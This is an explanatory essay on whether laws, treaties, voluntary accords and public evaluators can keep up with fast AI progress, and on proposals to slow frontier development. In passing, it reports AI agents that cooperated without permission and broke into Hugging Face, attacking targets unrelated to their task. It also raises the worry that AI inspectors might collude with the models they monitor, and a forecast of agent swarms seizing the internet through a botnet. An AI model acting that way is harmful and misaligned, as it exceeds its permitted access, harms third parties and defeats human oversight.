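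| Law | First bill to enforcement | Gain in efficiency | Growth in largest runs | New OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 5.3 years | 330-fold | 1,500-fold | 16 |
| California's SB 53 | 1.9 years | 8-fold | 14-fold | 6 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1.8 years | 7-fold | 12-fold | 5 |

The fourfold rate roughly matches the actual growth in training compute. GPT-3, the best-known language model of early 2021, took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as much. If chip prices had stayed constant, an ability that cost $26 million to train when the Commission made its proposal would have cost about $80,000 when enforcement began.

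These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Numbers and definitions in laws go out of date quickly as models improve, but a duty to assess risks and report accidents does not. The EU also agreed on rules for general-purpose models 13 months after ChatGPT appeared. However, the laws that passed faster also require less, since California lets companies decide how strict their own safety frameworks should be.

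### International bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, five years after it set up a committee on the subject. Countries that ratify it must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty takes effect once five countries have ratified it. It exempts national defence, gives countries some choice in how they apply it to private companies, and sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

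The United Nations General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. It planned the first full dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva. The panel summarises research but may not prescribe policy. Every country can speak in the dialogue, including the many that have no frontier developer, but the discussions are not binding.

Governments have also held four AI summits in 27 months, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits produced declarations and promises, none of them legally binding. America and Britain declined to sign the declaration in Paris.

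Britain has proposed an AI compact for the G20. G20 agreements have no legal force, so each member would have to write the compact into its own laws, at its own speed.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have moved quickly but promised little. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). After the Washington summit, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two official announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026),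 match closely, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree*).

An incident channel works only if both sides know when to use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as a serious incident or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who fears that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

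The Hugging Face break-in shows how that might happen. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether a developer had lost control of its agents or an American agency had ordered the break-in. A channel between the two governments wouldn't have helped at first, because a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI took more than two months to understand what was happening. Still, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, have good reason to want the two governments to make a habit of talking before they need to.

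The leaders' statements since then have been mixed. A week after the Washington summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while Xi asked for joint efforts to keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because a satellite can't show whether an officer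 or a program chose a target.

Nothing the two presidents have announced restricts a developer in either country. The binding AI rules that the American government imposed in the week of the Shenzhen meeting were further limits on China's access to advanced chips.

### Promises and bills in the United States

At home, the Trump administration has relied on voluntary arrangements. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a June 2026 executive order that sets up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. The order came 17 months after Trump revoked President Biden's compulsory reporting rules. A successor can cancel such an order as easily as a president can issue it.

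On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works. Independent board members should oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

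The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did small companies such as Magic. The accord's main advantage is speed, since it came ten weeks after the alert at OpenAI. A law could hardly have come so soon, but companies that ignored it could be punished.

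Congress has been discussing such laws since at least June. That month, according to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules based partly on state laws, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft. By early December there were three main proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

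Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of these binds anyone yet, and any bill still pending will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. If the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act by July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029. At the usual rate, training efficiency would by then have improved about tenfold from December 2026.

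### What public evaluators can afford

Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public evaluators, had a budget of about £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU's AI Office had about 125 employees, many of whom work on things other than frontier models. The Institute for Progress has proposed at least $84 million a year for the American testing centre. Anthropic spent $84 million on compute and infrastructure every 19 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

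Evaluators don't need to match that, because testing a model costs far less than developing it. Salaries are a harder problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that salary, $84 million would pay for 210 people and leave nothing for computers. Karpf expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees they work beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

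Evaluators also have little time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, almost two-thirds of the four months that usually pass between OpenAI's models. If six companies each produced three models a year, assessing all 18 as thoroughly would keep four such teams busy all year. This is affordable, but the teams would need staff with rare skills, and the companies would have to give them access.

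Governments could charge AI companies for public evaluation, just as American national banks already fund their federal supervisor through fees. A 0.5% charge on Anthropic's compute spending of close to $40 billion a year would raise about $200 million, enough to hire 500 evaluators at $400,000 each. Lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for why public evaluation bodies are small.

### Rules that can change without a new law

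A legislature can avoid voting on every adjustment by putting a formula in the law or letting an agency revise the details. For example, the European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months. They can extend that period to six months, which is still only a tenth of the time the whole Act took.

Treaties can work this way too. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it took effect less than 16 months later. A large majority of its members can vote to speed up the cuts, and the decision binds the others without new ratification. AI would be harder to govern this way, though, because industry could replace those chemicals, whereas a country that gives up a stronger AI model has no substitute for it.

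A formula that lowers a compute threshold on a fixed schedule assumes that efficiency will keep improving at its past rate. Suppose a law passed in October 2025 had cut its threshold to a third every year, to match the usual gain in efficiency. If METR's central estimate is right and better methods account for the whole speed-up, Anthropic's efficiency grew about 36-fold over the next year. By October 2026, the threshold would then have been about 12 times too high for Anthropic's models.

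An agency could have noticed this and corrected the number, but only with access to data that companies keep from the public. The power to update a rule is therefore of little use unless the agency can also demand information. An agency that can tighten a rule quickly can usually also loosen it quickly, and companies will ask for looser rules.

### Overseers that use AI

If AI speeds up development, it might speed up oversight too. Amodei thinks well-directed AI systems will be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built ones. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, so an agency with a fixed budget for running models can do far more tests each year.

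People soon become the bottleneck, however. If a review takes one specialist ten months and AI does half the work almost instantly, the review still takes five months. If AI does 90% of the work, the review takes one month. No improvement in the AI can shorten that last month, which might go on interviews, judgement and arguments with the company. Some delays also serve a purpose. Hearings and appeals give people time to object, and a regulator that skipped them because it trusted its software would soon, and rightly, lose in court.

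AI inspectors are also hard to trust. An agency would usually have to rent its models from the companies it inspects, and those companies' unreleased models may be stronger. In the Hugging Face incident, agents worked together without permission, so an AI inspector might cooperate with the models it was monitoring. But better automated monitoring might also have caught those agents before the break-in. AI is already useful for searching logs and running tests, where people can check a sample of its work, but it is not yet reliable enough to make the final decision on whether a model is safe.

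### The case for slowing down

If institutions can't speed up enough, development could slow down. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted the ability to slow it, and in September Amodei (2026) argued for using that ability in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says he was convinced by two things. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task.

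Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That period runs from March to September 2027, long before the main measures of the SAFE AI Act could start. The forecast is his own judgement, with no published calculation to support it. If he is even roughly right, laws now in draft would take effect too late to prevent the first such attack, and only the companies or an emergency order could stop it in time.

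He proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help, partly because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

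In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

His case depends on developers using the extra time well. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers had little to learn from them. Current models can do these things, and he believes that studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Hugging Face investigation offers some support for this view, since it identified a possible cause in the model's training that researchers could not have found by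 studying 2023 chatbots.

A slowdown helps most where institutions are already fast. If effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, it grows about 110-fold in the 1.9 years that California needed for its law. With half as many doublings a year, it would grow only 11-fold. Over the 5.3 years that the EU needed, it would grow about 500,000-fold at the normal pace and 700-fold at half that pace. Progress would have to slow to little more than a third of its normal pace before a law that took five years faced no more change than California's did. A slowdown therefore can't replace quicker lawmaking, and a government that wants one should also prepare the rules and inspectors needed to make use of the time.

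### Who would control the slowdown

Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't trust his plan. When Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. According to Basu, its leaked prospectus described how the company could become worth more than $2 trillion, while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf thinks every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any part that hindered it.

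Karpf also objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the law requires them to and can fine them heavily. Without that threat, he expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He cites another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and too dependent on Anthropic's permission to be a real check on the company.

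Much of Karpf's argument is convincing. Anthropic decided which of METR's evidence the public could see, and it has already withdrawn one commitment to pause. But his objections are mostly about who controls a slowdown, and they would be much weaker if a government required the evaluators, paid them and protected their access. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators, and his November essay asks for legislation on the whole plan. If he is sincere, Anthropic should support a version that it can't revise.

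### China and delayed benefits

Bessent makes the usual argument against slowing, that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Amodei partly agrees. He wants to keep export controls and doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he thinks a coordinated slowdown could preserve America's lead.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is difficult when Chinese models are only about six months behind. Bessent believes that China is probably many years behind in chips, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to overtake, but they have come this close with far less computing power. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a long halt by America alone, but not against embedded evaluators, which take little time from development, or delays of a few weeks or months, such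 as those Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted. A slowdown of a year or more probably needs Chinese cooperation, and the incident channel still provides far less than that would require.

Slowing down would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a two-year slowdown delayed those cures by two years, many people who might have lived would die.

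Carlsmith calculates that a two-year delay would be worthwhile for people alive today if it reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than about 1.5 percentage points. They would probably lose less from the delay than this calculation implies, because scientists could keep using existing models, which are already strong.

### Whether existing law is enough

Some people think that governments already have most of the powers they need. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for harm from their products. American law against unfair and deceptive business practices applies to a new model on the day it comes out, so the agency doesn't have to wait for Congress. Kapoor and Narayanan's view that society will take up AI gradually also supports this position.

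General laws of this kind are the best way for institutions to keep pace with most AI products. A rule against deceiving customers needs no update when efficiency triples, and a bank regulator can ask the same questions about a new model as about an old one. General laws also let governments act on harms that nobody predicted.

Existing laws work less well inside a laboratory. Consumer law barely applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't sold them to anyone. Computer crime laws usually require intent, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack. Lawsuits could make companies more careful, but they come after the damage, and a company can't pay more than it has. If one accident could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, the threat of being sued is too weak to make any but the richest developers careful enough.

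Existing law therefore leaves a narrow gap, covering perhaps a dozen companies during the months when they train and test their strongest models. A short law could fill it by giving inspectors the right to enter, see the data and order a stop. Legislators could write such a law without deciding how many FLOP make a model dangerous, and they wouldn't need to rewrite it every time developers found a better way to train.
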